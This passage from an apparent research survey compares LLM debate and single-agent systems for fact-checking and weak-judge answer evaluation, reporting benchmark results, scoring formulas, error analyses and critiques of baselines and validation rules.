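| Reasoning from evidence to verdict | 2.49 | 3.59 | 55.6% | 16.1% |

A difference of about one point on a five-point scale is clear, and clearer than the difference in accuracy. However, HerO's explanations were easy to beat. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the claim was that Hunter Biden had no experience in Ukraine or the energy sector when he joined the board of the gas company Burisma, and HerO's only justification for its verdict was "No former experience stated." A single model trained to write longer explanations might close much of the gap. The raters also saw only correct verdicts, so the test doesn't cover the danger that a good explanation can make a wrong verdict convincing.

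### Single systems that score higher

DebateCV's tests use one benchmark. The training and test claims come from the same collection and were annotated under the same rules, so a judge could do well by learning the annotators' habits. He and colleagues did not test whether the trained judge would keep its advantage on other claims, such as those in SciFact or from a later year.

Larger or newer single models have also passed DebateCV's 72.8%. Yoon and colleagues reached 75.2% on the same 500 claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists InFact with GPT-4o, which needed no training, just below DebateCV at 72.4%. Two of DebateCV's developers later helped build SkillCheck, a system without debate. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) describe how they turned the published guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions that SkillCheck's single agent can consult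 while it searches and decides. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from 2026, the agent scored 76.9% with the guidelines and 73.9% without them.

These systems ran their own searches, and Chen and colleagues removed duplicates, leaving 491 claims. The results therefore do not rule out that a debate would help the same models, but anyone choosing a system now can get DebateCV's accuracy without one. SkillCheck's macro-F1 was only 0.48, so it still did poorly on the rare verdicts.

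SkillCheck also made a new mistake on the Nigeria claim, which it should have supported. Without the guidelines, the agent found estimates of 53–54% for the urban share and accepted them as close enough to 52%. With the guidelines, it required direct statistical evidence for 2020, found none and answered "not enough evidence". HerO had also got this claim wrong, by refuting it too quickly.

### ART: a tournament of arguments

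Judges in other debate systems have different duties. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), where debaters retrieve evidence during the debate, the judge gives a verdict only if the debaters still disagree after the last round. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a model writes arguments for and against the claim. The judge compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument, one pair at a time, and picks the stronger or declares a tie. A formula, rather than the judge, then determines the final verdict.

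ART first converts the results into relative strengths with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Each argument gets a strength θ such that

P(a beats b) = θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b)

and the strengths of all the arguments about the claim add up to 1. The judge has also given each argument a score between 0 and 1 without comparing it with others. In its standard setting, ART averages this score with θ to obtain the argument's final strength, s. It then calculates the balance between the two sides:

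d = product of (1 − s) over the attacking arguments − product of (1 − s) over the supporting arguments

If d is positive, the claim's score rises from its starting value t to t + d(1 − t). If d is negative, the score falls to t + dt. The verdict is "true" if the result is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

Suppose ART had one argument on each side of the New Zealand claim. The supporting argument cites the rejected amendments, and the attacking one cites the text of the Act. Suppose also that the judge scores both at 0.6 but prefers the attacking argument. With only one comparison, θ is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Averaging θ with the scores gives final strengths of 0.8 for the attack and 0.3 for the support, so d = 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If the claim started at 0.5, its score falls to 0.25 and the verdict is "false". With one argument per side, the average always puts the winner at 0.5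 or higher and the loser at 0.5 or lower, so the verdict follows the judge's preference unless the strengths tie. The formula matters more when each side has several arguments.

Wadhwa and colleagues see transparency as ART's main advantage. A user can find and dispute the argument that decided the verdict, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The tests of ART used statements made from medical examination answers, general-knowledge questions that require several steps (StrategyQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The judge had no retrieved evidence and had to answer true or false, so the results don't measure how well it reads sources or when it abstains. The table gives accuracy in percent with one argument on each side.

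| Method | Medical statements | StrategyQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone, reasoning step by step | 74.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| ART, 70B model arguing and judging | 69.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone, reasoning step by step | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.4 |
| ART, 8B model arguing, 70B model judging | 63.6 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| ART, 8B model arguing and judging | 56.0 | 59.2 | 68.2 |

The 70B model was more accurate on all three sets when it answered alone than when it judged arguments. ART helped some weaker models. With Mistral 7B writing the arguments and the 70B model judging, accuracy on StrategyQA was 70.0%, compared with 59.4% for Mistral alone. But anyone who can run the 70B model as a judge could get better accuracy by asking it the question directly. A judge that only compares two short arguments may be unable to use much of the information about the subject from its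 training.

Adding a second level of arguments, which support or attack those on the first level, lowered the 70B model's accuracy to 56.0%, 58.2% and 63.0%. With two arguments on each side and no second level, its accuracy stayed close to the figures in the table.

### RADAR: judging what a claim leaves out

A claim can be literally true and still mislead. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, give the example of a politician who takes credit for cutting the national debt by 15% after it had risen by 20% in the same term. Such a claim does not suit debaters who must argue that it is true or false. In their system, RADAR, one debater, playing a politician, builds the most persuasive case for the claim that the evidence allows, and the other, playing a scientist, looks for missing context, weak support and selective framing. Both read the same retrieved passages. The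 judge can answer "true", "half-true" or "false".

There are up to three rounds, for opening statements, rebuttals and closing statements. After each round, RADAR uses the probabilities that the judge model assigns to its possible answers to decide whether to stop. It calculates

stop margin = P(stop) − P(continue)

and also takes the probability of the most likely verdict. The debate ends early only if both numbers reach their thresholds. For Llama 3 8B, the thresholds were −0.15 for the stop margin and 0.7 for the verdict. If the judge gave "stop" a probability of 0.6 and "continue" 0.4, the margin of 0.2 would be sufficient, but a 0.65 probability of "half-true" would keep the debate going. The second condition is meant to protect half-truths from a hasty verdict. The rule ended 1,111 of 2,000 debates early with Llama, but only 107 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so the saving depends heavily on the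 model.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the roles with the claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did, but in 2012, and the claim implied a connection with the war that began in 2022. The judge called the claim true after an advocate and a critic debated it, but half-true after the debate between the politician and the scientist.

However, the critic in the first debate had also pointed out that the sale came before the war and that linking the two was misleading, so both judges had read about the omission but only one acted on it. The judges also had different instructions. The one in the politician–scientist debate had to consider whether the claim had credible support, whether it fitted "common sense and universal human values" and how it would affect families. With retrieved evidence, macro-F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62 under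 the new roles, but the change in the judge's instructions could account for some of that gain.

Tang and colleagues tested RADAR on 2,000 political claims from PolitiFact-Hidden, a benchmark built around omitted context. With GPT-4o mini and retrieved passages, RADAR had an accuracy of 77.7%, while a single-agent version of the same system had 58.4%. Macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy here, because 1,501 of the 2,000 claims are false and a program that always answered "false" would be 75.1% accurate. Macro-F1 was 0.63 for RADAR and 0.51 for the single agent, and it would be 0.29 for that program.

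The single agent was also a weak baseline. On gold evidence, it scored 68.7%, while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 78.5% with an added method for finding hidden assumptions. RADAR still scored highest, at 83.6%, but it led the better of these two results by only 5.1 points, compared with 14.9 over the single agent. Tang and colleagues do not report results for the step-by-step prompt on retrieved passages, where RADAR's advantage looks largest. In a small test with 50 claims of each kind, one agent using Llama 3 8B got 61.3% right and two debaters got 64.0%, a difference of four claims. Adding a journalist as a third debater reduced accuracy to 58.0%.

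RADAR's clearest strength is that it seldom labels a half-truth as true. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it mislabeled 45 of 406 half-true claims this way, compared with 155 for FIRE, a single-agent system that alternates between searching and checking. But RADAR also gave the wrong verdict on more of the 93 true claims, 40 compared with FIRE's 20. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a scientist who must look for gaps can raise minor objections that change the verdict on a true claim to "half-true".

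RADAR's accuracy on AVeriTeC was 74.1%, but its F1 for half-truths was only 0.24. The closest equivalent of a half-truth in AVeriTeC is conflicting evidence. RADAR's accuracy is not comparable with DebateCV's because the two systems used different evidence and verdict labels.

Tang and colleagues also read 50 of RADAR's errors on the political claims. In 28 of them, the system had ignored an explicit condition in the claim, such as a date, a percentage or a group of people. HerO made the same kind of error on the Nigeria claim. Checking the cited passage against the wording of the claim could catch many such errors without a debate.

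## Checking the evidence that debaters cite

The value of checking cited passages depends on whether a fact-checking system more often misreads its evidence or fails to retrieve the decisive passage. A verifier that checks the cited passages may correct a misreading, which another search can't do. If the decisive passage was never retrieved, the verifier has no access to it, but another search may find it.

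### Missing evidence or misread evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues designed their study to tell these failures apart. They tested 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to defeat fact-checking systems, and 100 from AVeriTeC. There were no debaters, and one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did all the reading. The researchers kept a record of four steps:

1. Retrieval finds candidate passages for a query.
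2. Search control chooses the queries and decides whether to search again.
3. The judge reads up to eight passages and gives a verdict.
4. A validation program checks the judge's reply against fixed rules. If the reply breaks a rule, the program replaces the verdict with "not enough information".

The researchers first made retrieval easy by using tiny collections that held only gold evidence. The FEVER collection had 46 passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection of annotators' questions and answers. One search gave the judge all the gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

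The system still got 78 claims wrong. Of these, 62 had gold evidence, and the judge had all of that evidence in 56 cases. The most common mistake, abstaining on a supported or refuted claim, accounts for 33 of those 56 errors. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the validation program replaced with an abstention.

The judge's own abstentions often came from a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. On another claim, it did not divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. An opposing debater might have supplied the missing step in such cases, though the study did not test this.

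More elaborate search methods made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search but did not improve accuracy. They had little room to improve it because one search already finds almost everything, so the larger collections described below are a better test of searching.

### How validation rules can do harm

The program applied four rules. The table shows what happened to the verdicts it replaced in the easy condition.

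| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | For "supported" or "refuted", at least one passage that the judge assessed the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", a statement by the judge that the evidence covers what the claim asserts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
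| Conflict | "Conflicting evidence" whenever passages point in opposite directions, and only then | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | For claims that report a statement, evidence of who said it, what they said and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The judge refuted the Labor Day claim in its reasoning but labelled it "supported". The search had found a sentence saying that the holiday honours the contributions in question, and the judge had marked that sentence as refuting the claim. The stance rule correctly flagged the mismatch, but the program could only abstain, so the verdict was still wrong even though the judge had assessed the passage correctly. The same contradiction occurred on five claims, and taking the verdict from the judge's passage assessments would have corrected all five.

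The attribution rule did the most damage. Words such as "said", "declared" or "according to" triggered a second model call to check whether the evidence established the reported statement. One AVeriTeC claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared as of March 11, 2020". The judge had a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date and correctly answered "refuted". Although the claim did not quote anyone, the word "declared" triggered a review, which withdrew the verdict. Another claim, that 35% of revenue goes to states, triggered a review because the program mistook "states" for a verb.

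On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. A program that always answered "refuted" would have got 66 right. On FEVER the rules added one correct verdict, and on FEVER 2.0 they made no net difference. The rules did more harm on AVeriTeC because its real-world claims more often report what someone said, and the correct verdict more often depends on an inference.

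Pavlíček and colleagues do not recommend removing the rules, because a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader. They recommend recording each verdict before and after validation, so that abstentions caused by a bad rule are not blamed on an overcautious judge. A failed check could also send the reply back to the judge instead of forcing an abstention, so that the judge could correct a slip like the one on Labor Day.

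### The same claims with full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. With a single search, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.0% on FEVER, from 74.2% to 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0% to 36.0% on AVeriTeC. The errors on claims with gold evidence also changed:

| What went wrong | Small collections | Full collections |
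|---|---|---|
| The collection did not contain all the gold evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of it | 0 | 28 |
| The system found it but did not pass it all to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| The judge had all of it, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **62** | **90** |

Missing evidence now accompanied most of these errors. The increase came entirely from AVeriTeC, where 60 of the 99 claims whose annotations cited web pages lacked at least one of those pages in their collection. The AVeriTeC figures also measure different things in the two conditions. With the small collections, "all of it" means every answer the annotators wrote, while with the full ones it means at least one passage from every page they cited, and that passage may not be the relevant one.

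On Wikipedia claims, the system did about as well as before when the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". It did much worse when the correct verdict was "not enough information", getting 14 of 65 right instead of 49. It had been easy to abstain with the small collections because they often contained nothing on the subject. In the full Wikipedia, the search found related pages, and the judge usually treated them as decisive.

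Forty-eight firm verdicts on those claims disagreed with the annotators and still passed the validation rules. The rules test only whether the judge's reply is consistent with its own reading of the passages, so a reply that is consistent with a misreading will pass. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the 48 verdicts against the passages, so some may have been justified.

Searching more did not recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim. It scored four points higher than a single search on FEVER, six higher on AVeriTeC and five lower on FEVER 2.0, all within the margin of error. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than the single search. In a simpler method, the model judged whether the evidence was sufficient before searching again. This method gained one to four points in one run but showed no consistent gain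 in another. Differences this small are hard to interpret, since the judge changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims when the researchers reran the single-search system.

### Ten judges with identical evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether the errors were limited to one small model by giving ten models the same passages for each claim. The models had between 9 and 122 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. All ten abstained on some of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled "supported" or "refuted", ranging from 17 claims for the smallest model to 82 for the model that abstained most often.

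The abstentions clustered on certain claims. At least seven of the ten judges abstained on each of 26 claims, so a majority vote would also have produced an abstention. The researchers did not confirm that the evidence in this test was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been reasonable.

This time, the validation rules were applied without the attribution review, and they replaced 114 verdicts across the ten judges. They removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. The effect ranged from four more correct verdicts for one judge to 15 fewer for another, which often answered "supported" while reporting low coverage of the claim. A rule that works with one judge may therefore need different thresholds for another.

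Verdicts also often contradicted the passage assessments, as in the Labor Day example. In 27 cases from eight judges, the verdict was the opposite of what every confidently assessed passage indicated. The passage assessments supported the correct verdict in 19 of those cases.

### Tool-MAD: debaters with different search tools

If debaters all read the same passages, none of them can supply evidence that the search missed. *Tool-MAD* gives its two debaters different sources. One searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, and the other searches the live web. A debate runs as follows:

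1. Each debater writes a query, retrieves three documents and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. In later rounds, each debater reads the other's last answer, can rewrite its query and retrieves three documents again.
3. The debate ends early if both debaters give the same verdict and both answers score high enough on faithfulness and relevance.
4. After three rounds without such an agreement, a judge reads the whole debate, including the evidence and the average scores, and decides.

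Faithfulness measures how much of an answer its documents support. A model splits the answer into single statements and checks each against the retrieved text:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

If the documents support three of an answer's four statements, its faithfulness is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.7. With two supported statements it would be 0.5, and the debate would continue.

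Answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the claim. A model reads the answer and writes several questions it could be answering. A program then compares the meaning of each question with that of the original claim and averages the similarities:

answer relevance = (similarity₁ + similarity₂ + … + similarityₙ) / n

The threshold here is 0.8. Neither score measures truth directly, although correct answers scored higher on average than incorrect ones on all four benchmarks.

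Rewriting queries helped with a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott. The first queries returned figures for single seasons, and the debaters answered "not enough information". A later query for his career runs batted in returned the total, 1,860.

The table shows accuracy in percent on 200 claims per benchmark, with GPT-4o mini used throughout. FAVIQ consists of claims made from questions that people asked to find information.

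| System | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no evidence | 62.0 | 37.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 |
| One agent with retrieval | 62.0 | 24.0 | 66.0 | 24.0 |
| Debate, no evidence | 71.0 | 36.5 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| Debate, evidence retrieved once at the start | 72.0 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| Tool-MAD, both debaters search Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Tool-MAD, both debaters search the web | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
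| Tool-MAD, one of each | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |

Using different tools added 5.5 to 11 points over the better of the two versions with identical tools. Other parts of the design mattered less. Rewriting the queries added 2.5 points on FEVEROUS, 2.0 on FEVER, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ. Using the scores to control the debate helped on all four benchmarks, by at most 4.5 points. On FEVER, accuracy rose through the third round and fell slightly in the fourth.

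The comparison with other systems is less convincing. Tool-MAD beat a debate that retrieved evidence only once by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but the margin of error on its own scores was about six points either way. The single agent was also a weak baseline. On FEVEROUS and AVeriTeC, it did worse with retrieved documents than the model did with none, which suggests that it retrieved poor documents or used them badly. A fairer test would give one agent both search tools and as many calls as the debate. Without that test, the gain from combining two sources could come from better evidence and have little to do with debate.

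Tool-MAD scored 62.0% on AVeriTeC, also below the 70.2% that HerO, the single system trained on that benchmark, reached on a larger sample. With the stronger Llama 3.3 70B, Tool-MAD scored 66.5%. Its published prompts don't include a verdict for conflicting evidence, although AVeriTeC has one.

### PROClaim: courtroom roles and evidence added during debate

In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) describe PROClaim, a system with a plaintiff to argue for the claim, a defence counsel to argue against it, a presiding court, a critic, expert witnesses and three final judges. Five different models fill these roles.

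In PROClaim, a model rates each passage from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility before the debate, then multiplies the two ratings. PROClaim admits passages that score above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed and discards the rest. A passage with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.5 would score 0.45 and be marked as disputed despite its high relevance.

In each round, both counsels name a gap in their evidence, and the court refines their search queries. PROClaim then compares each new passage with those it already has:

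novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest existing passage

It adds only passages with a novelty of at least 0.20, so that repetition is not mistaken for additional evidence. The counsels also review their own arguments after each round. When the debate ends, the counsels swap sides and argue the case again. The three judges then read both debates and vote.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the system on 120 Check-COVID claims, all of them supported or refuted. They then removed one part at a time.

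| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROClaim | 81.7% | 210,900 |
| No new evidence during the debate | 74.2% | 188,900 |
| No swapping of sides | 77.5% | 147,300 |
| One judge instead of three | 78.3% | 195,900 |
| No self-review by the counsels | 80.8% | 247,300 |
| Ordinary debate with two debaters and one judge | 71.7% | 18,900 |

New evidence had the largest effect, raising accuracy by 7.5 points, or nine claims. Without it, the three judges agreed with each other more often but were right less often, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. The version without new evidence was also limited to three rounds instead of ten, which may account for part of the loss. Swapping sides led to five more correct verdicts but used about 30% of the tokens. Self-review made almost no difference to accuracy but saved tokens by ending debates sooner.

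These differences are uncertain because three runs of the full system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. The main result of 81.7% comes from a majority vote over the runs.

GPT-5 mini, the model that played the plaintiff, got 103 claims right (85.8%) when it answered alone in one call, with about 19 retrieved passages per claim. The full courtroom got 98 right with an average of 67.5 passages. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the extra computation is justified because PROClaim records which evidence it admitted and how each side used it. Such a record could help a human reviewer, but the experiments do not show that the courtroom makes a strong model more accurate.

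PROClaim also counts a claim as supported when its judges find the case inconclusive, by analogy with a defendant whose guilt nobody has proved. This would be unacceptable in fact-checking, because a newsroom that followed the rule would publish unproven claims as true. The test set had no claims with insufficient evidence, so PROClaim could not lose points for labelling such claims as supported.

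Confirming that a citation is real also does not settle what the study shows. In debates over the claim that heart muscle damage is not associated with COVID-19 in hospital patients, PROClaim's counsels cited real studies both before and after swapping sides. They treated the same autopsy studies as inconclusive when they argued for the claim and as direct evidence of damage when they argued against it. A model that checked the arguments for consistency gave them 8.5 out of 10, enough to raise PROClaim's confidence in its verdict. The judges still had to decide what the studies showed, and they correctly rejected the claim by two votes to one.

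### Removing poor evidence before a debate

PROClaim's admission test filters evidence before the debate begins. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also do this in *A Fact-Checking Framework with Denoising Evidence Retrieval and LLM-Based Debate Verification*. Their system, SLED, uses a trained verifier to remove retrieved passages that it does not judge both credible and necessary. A language model then reasons from two perspectives in a simulated debate, and a smaller model trained on the results gives the verdict. Yang and colleagues report the best results to date on HOVER and on CHEF, a Chinese benchmark, but they are for the whole system and do not show how much the filter contributed.

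*BiDeV* (2025), an earlier system without debate, filters passages by their relevance to specific questions about the claim. However, a relevant passage can still be outdated or false. The 2008 figure for Nigeria's urban population was relevant to the claim about the current share, and a false news report can be more relevant than anything else the search returns.

A filter can also remove a good passage, which debaters then cannot cite, whereas they can still challenge a bad passage that stays in the collection. Marking doubtful passages as disputed, as PROClaim does, reduces this risk.

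### What a source check can and cannot catch

Invented quotations are the easiest fault to catch, because a program can search the source for the exact words, as some experiments on judged debate do. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), an advocate and a sceptic debate research claims before an arbitrator, and the system attaches word-for-word excerpts from the sources. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, checks the excerpts. The system identified 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for ordinary debate. This percentage does not measure accuracy, though identifying contested claims may help a reader see where sources disagree.

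An entailment model can also detect a real quotation that has little to do with the claim. *R2VC* (2026) compares every retrieved passage with the claim and derives its own verdict from the results. It then checks whether the main model gave the same verdict and cited the passages that most strongly support the claim. For a refuted claim, such a check would also need to look for the passages that most strongly contradict it.

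Reading every passage is important because checking only the cited passages misses what the answer left out. An answer that gives Nigeria's urban share as 36% in 2008 would be faithful to its source even if it omitted the 52% figure. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) accounts for such omissions by multiplying faithfulness by the share of gold sources that the answer cites. If the gold source gave the 52% figure, an answer citing only the 2008 figure would score 1 × 0 = 0. This works on a benchmark but not on a new claim, for which nobody has selected gold sources. Even the most faithful model in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which used motor-racing data with a complete list of relevant facts, covered only 46% of those facts.

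A citation may also have played no part in the verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test this by removing the sentences that a model cited and asking it again. They repeat this over several rounds, so that other supporting sentences also disappear. A model that relies on the evidence should soon answer "not enough information". Their first measure is:

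immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy before it)

If accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, the sensitivity would be 0.25. A low value means the model mostly kept its verdicts, either because it had cited the wrong sentences or because it was answering from memory. In one example, a model no longer had the sentence showing that Queen was a British rock band formed in London, but it still answered "supported" and cited an unrelated sentence. Deng and colleagues found that untrained verifiers relied more on memory than on the evidence they were given. Training on pairs of examples, one with the decisive evidence and one without it, reduced the problem.

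None of these checks can catch a false source quoted correctly. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a claim that Paul Pogba had retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returned a BBC article and a conflicting one from Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as unreliable. A debater could quote the Mehr article word for word, and the quotation would be relevant and support the claim.

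To reject evidence from an unreliable outlet, a verifier needs information about the outlet. Ge and colleagues tried removing documents from sources with low credibility, ranking passages by credibility as well as relevance, and describing each source to the model that gives the verdict. They found that using credibility improved accuracy on claims with conflicting sources. But credibility ratings can be wrong or missing, and people are not reliable judges of sources either. The study's human annotators often overestimated the credibility of mainstream news outlets.

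A verifier must also act on information about a claim's source. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge abstained on four false claims even though the evidence showed that they came from satirical or fabricated news. It correctly answered "refuted" on two others because the story had begun as satire, but the attribution review withdrew both verdicts.

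## A critic that checks one proposed answer

A critic can test whether an accurate quotation supports the verdict, a step that source checks often miss. In proposer–critic debate, a proposer answers a question and argues for its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees and explains why, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct.

Unlike DebateCV's negative debater, a critic that finds nothing wrong can agree. The risk is that it agrees too easily, whereas an assigned opponent has to keep looking. In their programming tests, Elasky and colleagues told the critic that it would lose if it attacked a correct answer or let a wrong one pass. Across all their tests, critics endorsed a wrong answer on 7–20% of problems and objected to a correct one on 1–11%.

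### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 rather than fact-checking tasks. In each puzzle, a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The study used five pairs of models. In each, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic could not help just by revealing hidden text, as debaters do in some earlier experiments.

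In the full debate, both sides gave two rounds of speeches after the critic's opening. In consultancy, the proposer defended the same answer alone. The table gives macro-F1 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The critic's scores are calculated from its published error counts. "Judge alone" means the judge saw only the problem and the proposed answer.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Critic | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
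|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5 122B / Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss 120B / gpt-oss 20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points on the first three pairs. On the other two, the differences of +1.4 and −0.2 points were within the margin of error, although a real gain of up to about three to five points could have gone unnoticed.

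Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer on 18.3% of the puzzles after consultancy and on 8.3% after debate. The figure fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5 35B. These judges seldom rejected a correct answer in either format. A proposer's defence makes a judge more willing to agree whether or not the answer is right, and the critic gave the judges specific reasons to refuse.

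Part of the gain on code depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own test, and Qwen3.5 35B sometimes invented bugs in correct programs as a result. With a simpler prompt, its score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate barely changed. This reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate for this pair.

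The choice of baseline matters even more in mathematics. A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added three pairs on mathematics problems and counted gains over consultancy on five of the eight pairs. One of the new gains was for gpt-oss, where the judge scored 0.68 with consultancy and 0.75 with debate. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw the answer without any speeches, so the proposer's defence had lowered its score and debate only restored it. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain from debate in mathematics was 15.5 points over consultancy and 4.9 points over the judge alone.

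A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 could exaggerate the benefit of debate, because it gives a lower score to a judge that nearly always agrees with the proposer, even when that judge is no less accurate. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also raised accuracy by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 percentage points on the three original pairs that gained, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of measure.

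Five or even eight pairs is a small sample, and earlier tests found the opposite. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, using smaller models such as GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 nano as the judge. Debate did worst in a format with two proposers. When both had written wrong programs, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after debate and 62% after consultancy, apparently because the judge acted as if one of two confident opponents had to be right. Elasky and colleagues later blamed much of the problem on faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions in the programming benchmark. That does not explain the results on logic puzzles, where debate between one proposer and a critic also did worse than consultancy (72.6% against 78.0%) unless the debaters could choose the best of four speeches.

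### A critic better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues infer two conditions for a critic to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge alone at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the table, the critic scores 12 to 20 points higher than the judge on the three pairs that gained, is level with it on the smaller Qwen pair, and scores lower on gpt-oss.

The stronger model's criticism helped only where the judge was clearly worse than it at checking answers. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them on all five pairs, so that difference doesn't explain why its criticism helped on only some of them.

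Replacing the judge tests this more directly. When the 122B Qwen model judged the same programming debates, it scored 0.80 without any speeches, compared with 0.66 for the 35B model. With debate, it scored 0.84, but debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer reliable.

This limits what the result means for fact-checking. Elasky and colleagues use a weak judge to represent a supervisor who is less capable than the system being supervised. A newsroom has no such reason to choose a weak judge. If it can run the stronger model as a critic, it can also use that model as the judge, or even take the critic's opinion as the decision. On the three successful pairs, the judge's score after debate was within about three points of the critic's own, so the judge added little.

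Extra computation does not explain the gain on code in any simple way. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer. Compared with using one consultant, the larger Qwen pair gained 2.1 points, an unreliable difference, and the smaller pair lost 5.6. Elasky and colleagues did not report a majority vote over several independent judgments by the same judge, which would be the closest equivalent of self-consistency here.

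### A judge that checks the criticism

The second condition is that the judge must check criticisms. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' explanations and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts after full debate, the three successful judges had checked in 91–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges more often summarised the arguments. No human verified Claude Opus's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be ordinary sampling error.

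In one gpt-oss debate, a program had to print 1 when its input was zero, but it printed 4. The critic said that the program failed on this input, but misstated the value it printed. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

When the method worked, the criticism led the judge to try a new test. Another programming task asked for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. For *n* nodes the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. With three nodes, the minimum is 5, but the program accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples from the task description and passed the program. After the critic stated the true minimum, the judge worked through an input that neither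 speaker had tried and found the error.

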